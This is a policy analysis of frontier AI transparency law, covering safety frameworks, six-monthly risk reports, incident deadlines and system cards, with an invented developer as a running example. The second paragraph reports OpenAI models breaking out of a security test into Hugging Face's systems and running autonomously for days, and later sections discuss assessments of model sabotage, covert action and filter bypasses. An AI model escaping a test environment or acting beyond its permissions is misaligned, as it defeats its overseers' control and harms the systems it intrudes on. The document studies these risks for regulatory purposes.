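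Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The case suggests that even this is hard to enforce when the company writes the plan and later explains what it meant.

The dispute returned in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) noted that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. That weakens any later use of the February defence, but it is little evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. SB 53 did not help much with the breach either, because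 the breach fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

### Changing the framework

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also let a company rewrite a framework it doesn't want to follow. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish its justification for any material change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. Anthropic's proposal would require only a description of the process for making changes. The EU code requires developers to send the AI Office a log of what changed and why.

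Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

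Version 3.0 widened an exception already in the old pledge. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same abilities without them, though it would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

SB 53 also probably never covered the pledge. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. A company can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put less into the document that the law makes it follow. It can then drop a promise from the voluntary policy without even having to publish a reason. Anthropic did publish its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with revisions by xAI and Google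 DeepMind that weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

There is a good argument for letting companies make such changes. They write frameworks about abilities no model has yet, and some of their guesses will be wrong. If one careful company stops while others continue, the public may still end up with equally dangerous models from less careful developers. Companies would also make very few promises if they could never withdraw them. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company most wants to drop it. Published reasons let outsiders criticise the decision, but they don't replace the protection the pledge offered.

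Developers need some freedom to amend their frameworks, but the 30-day rule leaves a loophole. Suppose that on 1 October Larkfield finds that Next has crossed a threshold above which its framework forbids internal use. On 2 October it deletes the threshold, and on 3 October its engineers start using Next. It publishes the new framework and a justification on 31 October. A strict court might hold Larkfield to the old version until the new one was public, but neither text clearly requires that. There is no evidence that Anthropic did anything like this.

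OpenAI's framework is now going through a similar test. Under the 2025 version, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, says that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that the company will rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run, and had stopped a significant number of other Astra projects until they met a tougher security standard.

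These costly steps show that a voluntary framework can restrain a company, but they fell short of a complete halt. That may have broken the framework, depending on whether OpenAI had specified the Critical safeguards by then. OpenAI decides both what those safeguards are and whether it has met the standard. *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI began a limited release two days later.

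A minimum set by an agency would limit how far a company could weaken its framework. A simpler fix, which would work even without a minimum, is to let weakening changes take effect only 30 days after publication, and never for a model that has already crossed the threshold in question. Changes that strengthen the framework could apply at once. Under this rule, Larkfield would have had to keep Next switched off in October or ask a regulator for an exception. A company with a badly drawn threshold would be stuck with it for one model, so the law would need a quick way to grant exceptions.

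## What a six-monthly risk report must contain, and why six months

A risk report should cover how large the risks are now and whether the safeguards are working, because a safety framework covers neither. No law yet requires a public risk report, so the best evidence of what one could look like is the wording of Anthropic's June proposal and the risk reports Anthropic has already published about its own models.

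### What Anthropic would require

Anthropic's proposal would require each developer to summarise what its models can do in each of four risk areas. The summary must give a "representative picture" of what the developer knows.

That instruction is useful because tests of the same model can disagree. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares two results for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than the earlier Mythos 5, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a set of past problems from Anthropic's own research, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% and Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3%. A representative summary would give both results. The first alone would make Model 2 look like a minor improvement, while the second may exaggerate the improvement because Anthropic had left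 out problems that another earlier model already handled reliably.

The developer must also discuss material changes in capabilities since the last report. The proposal doesn't mention changes in the developer's own thresholds, which can matter as much. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Since May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic believes its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. A law could require a developer that changes a threshold to report once on its results against both the old and new versions.

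In the rest of the report, the developer lists the threat models it is tracking, shows which capabilities matter for each, and names the safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk in each of the four areas, including risk from internal use where appropriate.

The proposal doesn't define the "substantially riskier" internal models that a report must include, or set a cut-off date for the information. Larkfield could therefore publish a report in December that describes its models as they stood in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more exact on both points. It requires the company's reports to describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and to include any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. Lawmakers could copy both rules.

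### A model entry for one risk

The table shows what Larkfield's December report could contain on one biological threat. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | There is about a 1 in 2,500 chance that Larkfield's models will materially contribute to a biological attack with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the next six months. |
| Threat model | One person with basic science training uses a model to obtain, grow and spread a known pathogen. The model adds troubleshooting advice that this person could not easily find elsewhere. |
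| Models | Pro and Mini. Next knows about as much biology as Pro, but only 400 vetted employees can use it. |
| Capabilities | With an unfiltered Pro, 12 of 60 novices completed a laboratory planning exercise. With search engines alone, 4 of 60 did. Mini gave no measurable help. |
| Change since June | In the June report, 7 of 60 novices succeeded with Pro. Larkfield updated Pro in August. |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, a filter on every customer conversation, and bans for users who keep trying. |
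| Evidence on safeguards | Skilled testers got a complete and useful answer in 2 of 100 attempts. |
| Residual risk | 20 serious attempts × 0.001 added chance of success × 0.02 that get past the safeguards = 0.0004 |
| Weakest evidence | The number of serious attempts could be anywhere from 2 to 200, so the risk could be anywhere from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 250. |
| Reasons to revise | Someone publishes a way past the filter, or more than 20 of 60 novices succeed in a later trial. |

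A reader who disagrees with one part of this entry can work out how the estimate changes. For example, someone who expects 100 serious attempts would multiply the risk by five. Pro raised the success rate on a planning exercise by 13 percentage points, but nobody can measure how much that adds to the chance of a real attack, so the figure of 0.001 is a judgment. Larkfield should name the people who made it and give the range of their estimates.

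Anthropic's proposal doesn't require numbers. A figure like 1 in 2,500 may look more certain than it is, but a rating in words is just as uncertain and makes the uncertainty harder to see.

### The reports Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic's voluntary policy has required risk reports since February 2026, when the company published its first. That edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) is a little over 100 pages long. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the August edition has 186 pages.

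| Risk | Rating in February | Position in August |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages important work, such as safety research | very low but not negligible | raised to low |
| Automated research and development | very low | research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | very low but not negligible | February rating corrected to low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | low, with substantial uncertainty | threshold rewritten, and models do not meet it |

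Neither report has a section on cyberattacks, although Anthropic's own proposal would require the company to include one in its reports if Congress passed it as written. thezvi found this odd and suggested that Anthropic doesn't consider cyberattacks catastrophic enough on their own.

The February report assesses risk in two ways, and the proposal doesn't say which a law should use. The first is how much Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. The second is how much risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A law should require at least the second, because otherwise each company can call its own contribution small while the total grows.

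#### How far a reader can follow the reasoning

The sabotage section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 65 pages long and rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that Anthropic would probably have noticed if a model were misaligned across a wide range of situations. For each kind of misalignment, the company considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Larkfield's entry has much the same structure, but it uses numbers where Anthropic uses words such as "unlikely" and "low".

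An outsider can follow each step but can't check how they combine. thezvi points out that there is no strict definition separating "very low" from "low". He also notices that Anthropic rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as low, so the total can't be very low. Yet The Next Web quotes Anthropic as believing that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. The company chose "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and senior staff disagreed about that choice. It was cautious, but readers couldn't have derived it from the eight claims.

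A long argument can also fail to support its conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as very low. The evidence has since become harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about Model 2 than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

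#### The filter that didn't run

The most useful disclosure in the August report concerns the filters that block help with biological weapons, a safeguard Anthropic had described in February. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

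Anthropic later had another of its models search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. The company's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

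Larkfield's entry shows why such a gap matters. Suppose 5% of serious attempts went through a route with no filter. The share getting past the safeguards would be

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069

The residual risk would rise from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 725. The gap would matter more than any likely error in the 2% figure, and an attacker who knew about the unfiltered route would choose it. A risk report should therefore state which routes to a model each safeguard covers and how effective it is on those routes.

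Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting its February rating. But its proposal wouldn't require developers to correct earlier reports, so a less candid company could fix a fault without mentioning it in its next report. A short clause requiring corrections would prevent this.

No developer except Anthropic appears to publish a regular assessment of the residual risk from all its models. Google DeepMind has published reports on individual Gemini models under its safety framework, and OpenAI puts most of its assessments in system cards. Microsoft's yearly transparency report covers responsible AI much more broadly. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures make it look worse than companies that have disclosed less, which is one reason to apply the same reporting duty to every developer.

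### Could a public reader reach the same conclusion?

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a risk report secret, such as the details of a working jailbreak. Under Anthropic's proposal, a reader of the public version should still be able to understand most of the reasoning and reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" to that of someone with all the developer's information.

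The standard lets developers withhold information as long as doing so doesn't change a reader's conclusion about the risk. Its weakness is that anyone who simply believes the published rating will reach a conclusion similar to that of someone who reads the full version. To test a report properly, an agency would have to remove the ratings first. It could then ask each member of a panel of specialists to estimate the risk from the public version, and again after reading the full version. Using the same panel twice keeps ordinary disagreements between experts from affecting the result.

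Suppose Larkfield's testers have found a phrase that makes Pro answer any question about pathogens, and the company has failed to fix the fault. The public report describes the filter, gives the 2% figure and leaves out the phrase. The typical panel member puts the risk at 1 in 20,000 after reading the public version and at 1 in 1,000 after reading the full one. If the agency's limit were a tenfold difference, this twentyfold difference would breach it.

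Larkfield could comply without publishing the phrase by writing, "Our testers know a reliable way past the filter, which we have not fixed and cannot describe. It is the main reason for our rating." A panel would then start from an estimate much closer to 1 in 1,000.

This works because the secret is bad news, which companies have little reason to invent. If Larkfield's decisive evidence were a secret security system that made Next almost impossible to steal, the same kind of sentence would be less convincing. A sceptical reader would keep a higher estimate, and the report could fail the test even if Larkfield were telling the truth. Someone independent would then have to examine the system and publicly vouch for it.

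Anthropic's August report is an example of how decisive evidence may be kept secret. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft with the company's internal records, and published the model's review. According to the review, as described by The Next Web, an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full was among the most informative about how well its models are aligned, and Anthropic could have published an abstract version. The review also described one part of the report as more reassuring than the full record supported, but called the section as a whole candid and largely faithful.

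This is not enough to show a breach. The redacted incident might change a reader's view of one argument without changing the overall rating, and a model's 24-minute review of its own developer is weak evidence either way. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who are outside the company, worked from the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But reviewing a report's arguments is different from comparing estimates made before and after reading the redacted parts.

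The February report raises a different problem with the wording. It publicly described the risk from known weapons as very low. Anthropic's systems contained the information that a filter was off, but the people writing the report had not considered the contractor platforms. Whether this would breach the standard depends on what it means for a developer to "have" information. If it means everything in the company's systems, honest writers could breach the standard by accident, but if it means only what the writers knew, a company could protect itself by not looking. A sensible rule would cover what the developer knew or would have found through a reasonable search, which for a company that advertises a filter would include checking where the filter runs.

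### Why six months

Anthropic doesn't explain in its proposal why it chose six months. It calls this a starting point and says reports may need to come more often if progress accelerates. The reason may be practical. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). This is weak evidence, because it concerns tests rather than reports and comes from the company that wanted more time. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has set an interval of three to six months for risk reports, and the first two came about six months apart.

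Outside reviewers also need time to assess each report. METR published its review of the August report's sabotage section on 20 October, 67 days after the report came out. If reports were due every three months, the next one would have followed within four weeks of that review.

The argument for a shorter interval is that models change quickly. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and more recent estimates are closer to four. The growth over any period is:

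growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

With a four-month doubling, six months gives 2^(6/4), or about 2.8.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 months | 8.0 times | 3.3 times |

If a six-monthly report covers information up to 30 days before publication, that information is seven months old by the time the next report appears. A report about models that manage two-hour tasks would still be the latest one when new models managed tasks of almost seven hours, if task length doubles about every four months. Reports every three months would limit the age of the information to about four months and the growth in task length to a factor of two.

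These figures measure ability, and risk doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. A model that can work for three times as long may be no better at helping a novice grow a virus, but a small improvement in hacking could make a new kind of attack possible. Better safeguards can also lower the risk while ability rises.

Progress also comes in jumps. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, between its February and August risk reports, and thezvi describes the improvement over the model in the February report as worth several releases. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers only Mythos Preview and rates the risk from its misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. The August report then missed the release of Claude Opus 5 because its information stopped at 15 July, before that release, as the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk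 model* (2026) notes.

### Reports triggered by dates, releases or events

A rule based on releases would have covered Mythos Preview and Opus 5, but it would miss a model like Next, which Larkfield never releases, and a safeguard that fails months after launch. A rule based on incidents is faster, but it applies only if a company notices that something has gone wrong and the event is serious enough to count.

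The public learned about two problems at Anthropic from its August report, which came out because a regular report was due. One was the missing filter, which did not involve a new release or any known harm. The other case began with an outside tip in April 2026. The Next Web reports that a few contractors had used a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. This case probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under any of the American texts, since no model weights were stolen and nobody was hurt.

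August was still about four months after Anthropic had dealt with them. The EU's Code of Practice has a better rule for this. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable has been materially undermined. A serious incident, a new way of using the model, or evidence that the original tests were unreliable could do that.

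The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last one. It can also skip it if it will put a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. If Larkfield left Pro unchanged after its March release, it wouldn't have to send the AI Office a regular update in September. It would still have to send an update if somebody published a reliable way past Pro's filter.

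| Rule | Regular interval | Earlier report if | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal-use summary | three months, or another reasonable schedule | the developer considers an update appropriate | a California state office |
| EU Code, model report | six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined | the AI Office |
| Anthropic's own policy | three to six months | a new model is significantly more capable or riskier | the public |
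| Anthropic's proposal | six months | no separate trigger, though some releases need a system card | the public |

SB 53's summaries may contain the least information, although they are the most frequent. The law calls for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but doesn't list what an assessment must cover. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a company sends. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries have the same weakness.

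Anthropic's policy has the most useful early trigger for reporting on internal models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. If Larkfield followed this rule and determined on 10 October that Next posed such risks, it would have to publish by 9 November. Under Anthropic's legislative proposal, it could wait until December.

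The proposal would work better with a similar trigger, extended to safeguards found not to work. Larkfield would publish a full report every six months, and a short update within 30 days if it began using a much riskier model or discovered a major failure. The six-month interval would then matter less, because the most serious news would be published within 30 days.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

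Incident reports go to governments and have much shorter deadlines. Anthropic's proposal and California's SB 53 allow 15 days, but SB 53 requires notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. Deadlines in the EU code range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for certain other harms, with five days for theft of model weights.

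Suppose Larkfield discovers on 3 March that someone has copied the weights of Next. A 72-hour rule would require it to tell officials by 6 March, while a 15-day rule would let it wait until 18 March. Officials could use the extra 12 days to warn other developers that use the same vulnerable software, though they couldn't retrieve the weights in either case. The early report will probably contain mistakes, since investigators rarely understand a break-in after three days.

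A law can require early warning without requiring a complete explanation. European data protection law requires notice of many data breaches within 72 hours and lets a company supply missing details later. Under the EU code, an AI developer similarly follows its first incident report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Anthropic's 15 days would be a reasonable deadline for a fuller account if a shorter notice came first.

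### How the EU handles medicines

The EU also uses a six-month interval for new medicines. By default, a company sends regulators a periodic safety update report every six months until the medicine goes on sale and for the first two years afterwards. It then reports once a year for two years, and every three years after that. That makes eight reports in the first ten years on sale, whereas an AI developer reporting every six months would publish 20. Regulators can set a different schedule for a particular ingredient, and many generic medicines are exempt.

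Each report estimates how many people have taken the medicine, reviews new evidence about side effects, and reassesses whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Drug companies have 70 days after the cut-off date to submit a six-monthly report, so Anthropic's 30-day limit is stricter. Drug companies also report individual suspected serious side effects within 15 days, so the periodic report often reviews information the regulator already has.

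A committee at the European Medicines Agency assesses these reports and can recommend keeping, changing, suspending or withdrawing a medicine's licence. Most assessments leave the licence as it is. A minority lead to changes in the product information, such as a new warning, and suspensions are rare. Regulators may have found the problems behind these actions through other sources, since they also have individual case reports, new studies and their own databases.

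AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine shows the limits of a six-month schedule. The EU authorised it on 29 January 2021. Doctors soon reported unusual blood clots, and on 7 April the European Medicines Agency concluded that these should be listed as a very rare side effect. That was 68 days after authorisation, long before the first six-monthly report was due. The agency had also asked makers of Covid-19 vaccines for monthly safety summaries, because so many people were receiving new products in a short time. When use grows fast, regulators shorten the interval and rely more on reports of individual cases.

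The later part of the medicines schedule doesn't suit AI developers. A medicine's active ingredient stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, so regulators can safely ask for fewer reports. But a developer keeps replacing its models with more capable ones. Relaxing the schedule for an old model would make more sense than relaxing it for the whole company. If Mini went two years without changes, Larkfield could review it once a year, as long as it still had to report any new way to bypass Mini's safeguards. Larkfield would keep reporting on Pro and Next every six months.

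Medicines regulators also have far better data. They can compare the number of patients who had blood clots with the number they would expect without the vaccine. Nobody can make that comparison for AI-assisted biological attacks, which are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence for or against Larkfield's estimate of 1 in 2,500. An agency would have to judge the tests, the safeguards and the reasoning, and it would need staff who can do that twice a year for every covered developer.

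## Which releases need a system card and what it must show

A system card describes one release, so Larkfield's card for Pro can omit Next, which the risk report should cover. The card should show customers and researchers what they are getting on the day Pro goes on sale.

The system card grew out of the model card, a one- or two-page document that researchers, mostly at Google, proposed in 2018 to describe what a model is for and how accurate it is for different groups of people. A system card also covers the filters and other software around the model, and usually the tests for severe risks. Companies don't use the names consistently, and Google still calls its documents model cards. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, either can serve as the "transparency report" that a developer must publish at release.

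### What the card must contain

| Content | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, a way to contact the developer | yes | yes | no |
| Risk assessments and their results | summaries, from large developers only | yes, if done under a safety framework | summary of test methods and results |
| Role of outside testers | large developers only | yes | no |
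| Safeguards | only as "other steps" under the framework | only as "any other step" under the framework | no separate item |
| Capabilities and limitations, intended and observed behaviour | intended uses only | intended uses only | yes |
| What has changed since earlier models | no | any substantial modification | yes, if it changes the risk assessment |

A large developer could arguably satisfy California's rules on risk with four sentences: "We assessed biological risk under our framework. Pro was below our threshold. An outside laboratory took part. We applied our standard filters." Nobody could check the second sentence without knowing what the test was. The statute encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice, but doesn't require them to.

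New York and Illinois copied California's list almost word for word, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act adds a requirement that the risk summaries be machine-readable. Researchers could then compare many cards at once, but only if developers reported similar tests.

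The FRONTIER Act would extend the items on risk to all frontier developers. But it would require disclosure of assessments conducted under a safety framework, and only large developers must have one. A smaller developer without a framework could report that it had no assessments to disclose.

Anthropic asks for more about how a model behaves and how the release changes the developer's earlier view of the risk. Its list is weaker on safeguards, which a developer would have to mention only where they affect something else on the list. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), did include safeguards. It also called for developers to update a card if they substantially revised the model, which the 2026 text does not require.

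The European model report is the most detailed, although it goes to the AI Office and not to the public. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how they ran and scored each test. They must also state the conditions under which their argument that the model is safe would no longer hold. A public card could include most of this without revealing anything dangerous.

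### Who decides that a change is material

In the three states, a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same test. Anthropic's test applies only when the general public gets access to a model. It requires a card if the model has materially greater ability or materially weaker safeguards, in any one of the four risk areas, than the models the developer has already deployed.

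Anthropic's test makes some sense alongside a six-monthly risk report. The public would learn little about catastrophic risk from a long card for Mini, and the testers could spend their time on Pro. However, the summary at the start of the same section of the proposal calls for a card whenever a developer releases a covered model "or add[s] a major new capability". If Mini is a covered model, it would need a card under the summary but not under the detailed provision. A legislature that copied the proposal would have to choose between them.

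California leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to the companies. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, but smaller developers don't have to. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law doesn't define "substantial" either. New York's regulator could define the term by rule, because the RAISE Act provides rulemaking authority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

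The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. The examples are a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of its weights. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set criteria, which is better than letting each company decide. But the definition seems to miss changes to the model itself. If Larkfield gave Pro extra training in hacking and sold it the same way as before, it could argue that it had neither released a new model nor changed how it deployed the old one.

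Anthropic doesn't say who would judge "materially" or how they would measure it. Larkfield's August update to Pro shows why this matters. The novices' success rate on the laboratory planning exercise rose from about 12% to 20%. But each group had only 60 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 21. Larkfield would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size.

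If the law required a card only for a statistically proven improvement, a company could avoid cards by running small trials. It would be better to require a card unless the developer can show that any improvement is small. The law could adapt its definition of "material" from American securities law, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A change to a model could be material if a competent specialist who learned about it would change an estimate of the risk or ask for different safeguards.

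The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose an agency treats a 20% higher score as material, and Larkfield releases a model every two months, each scoring 8% higher than the last. No release meets the 20% threshold, so none needs a card. But after three releases, the newest model scores 26% higher than the last one with a card (1.08³ ≈ 1.26). Anthropic's wording allows this because it compares each model with everything the developer has deployed. Comparing each model with the last one that had a card would solve the problem.

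### Three releases from 2026

The table applies the triggers to models above the relevant compute threshold.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model that matches an older one | card | card | only if it is materially stronger in a risk area or less well guarded |
| Same model with weaker safeguards | unclear | card if the change calls for a risk assessment | card if the difference is material |
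| New software around an unchanged model | unclear | card if the change calls for a risk assessment | unclear |
| Preview for selected customers | card, unless it is mainly for testing | the same, but the developer can sometimes delay publication | no card |
| Publishing the weights of a model already on sale | unclear | card if the change calls for a risk assessment | probably a card |
| Internal use only | no card | no card | no card |

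Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of the first row. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, that it was said to match the company's Fable 5.1 on most work. If its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the state laws require a report because it is a new model, whatever its capabilities. Anthropic's own proposal would require a card if the model were materially better at hacking or virology, which can't be determined from its performance on most work. It wouldn't need a card if it were no better than earlier models in any of the four areas and had equally strong safeguards.

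That result is hard to defend, because outsiders would have to accept Anthropic's word that nothing important had changed. A short card could give the test results behind that conclusion and refer readers to the earlier card for the rest.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. It is unclear whether California would treat the second as a "substantially modified version", since the weights are identical and the filters are separate software. Anthropic's wording handles this better, because weaker safeguards can require a card even when ability stays the same. The version with weaker safeguards needs a card if it comes out second, but if both come out on the same day, neither is "previously deployed", and the developer could claim that the comparison doesn't apply. The test also covers only general access, so a less protected version for approved customers would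 need no card.

One system card can cover both versions, as Anthropic's June card did for their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The EU code also allows a joint report when readers couldn't understand the assessment of one model without the other. A joint card should give separate results for each set of safeguards, because a jailbreak test on the version with stronger safeguards is weak evidence about the other version.

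GPT-6 Astra's test scores raise the question of whether new software around a model can be a major release. This software, often called a harness, passes information to the model, stores its notes and runs its tools. The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for Astra in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

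Suppose Larkfield first sold Pro with a basic harness and added one like OpenAI's six months later. The weights would be the same, but customers might be able to do much more. The FRONTIER Act could cover this as "adding a new feature" if the change called for a risk assessment. Anthropic's summary would cover it as a major new capability, but the detailed provision applies only to "deploying a covered model", which Larkfield had done six months earlier. Under California law, Larkfield would apply the rule in its own framework.

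New software should count as a major release when it produces a material gain in a risk area. A higher score on puzzle games isn't evidence of such a gain by itself, but is a good reason to repeat the tests for cyberattacks and other long tasks. Customers can also write a better harness, and no trigger applies then because the developer has released nothing. The original card should therefore include tests with the best software the developer can reasonably build or obtain.

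### Previews, published weights and internal models

Companies increasingly give a powerful model to a few customers first. California's law as enacted (California, 2025) exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A bank that uses a preview to write software is a user, so Larkfield would have to publish a report. If the bank has agreed to send weekly feedback, Larkfield might call the arrangement an evaluation. Illinois makes an exemption easier to claim by also excluding access that is mainly for research.

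Anthropic's proposal exempts all limited previews from the system card requirement. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations, would not have needed a card, although the company published one. After Astra's limited release, OpenAI planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT customers within days. Delaying a card by a few days does little harm. The exemption is harder to justify for a preview that lasts for months and reaches thousands of employees at large companies, because a stolen password could give an outsider the same access.

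The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise that would let a developer delay publication if it deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons. The developer would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time that deployment began, and publish it when it first deployed the model without those obligations. But the bill sets no time limit, so a model could go without a public card for as long as it stayed confidential.

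Developers should always have to publish a new card when they release the weights of a model that is already on sale. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model without the company's filters. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers this case, and Anthropic's test would probably cover it as a weakening of safeguards. Under the state laws, a developer could argue that a model with unchanged weights is neither new nor modified. The card for an open-weight release should include tests of the model after attempts to remove its safeguards, because attackers would use it that way.

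Once Larkfield sells Next, Next's system card should describe the months of internal use. Larkfield will have seen how Next behaves over thousands of hours of real work, which no test before release can fully imitate. The EU code already requires a description of how a model has been used, including in developing and overseeing other models.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, several developers released important models before publishing their cards, or without publishing one at all. OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research on 2 February and published the card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its card 20 August. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, which came out in April, and told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model".

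Google's excuse that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental wouldn't work under SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, because the public could already use the model. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 might work, because SB 53 wouldn't require a report if the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, however useful it was. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is exempt. A law could fix this by requiring developers that claim an exemption to say publicly which threshold the model falls below.

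A system card is much less useful if it comes late. Customers choose a model in the first days after a release, and outside researchers can't warn about a weak safeguard until they know what the developer tested. If Larkfield published Pro's card six weeks late and replaced Pro every six months, Pro would have no card for almost a quarter of its time as Larkfield's leading model.

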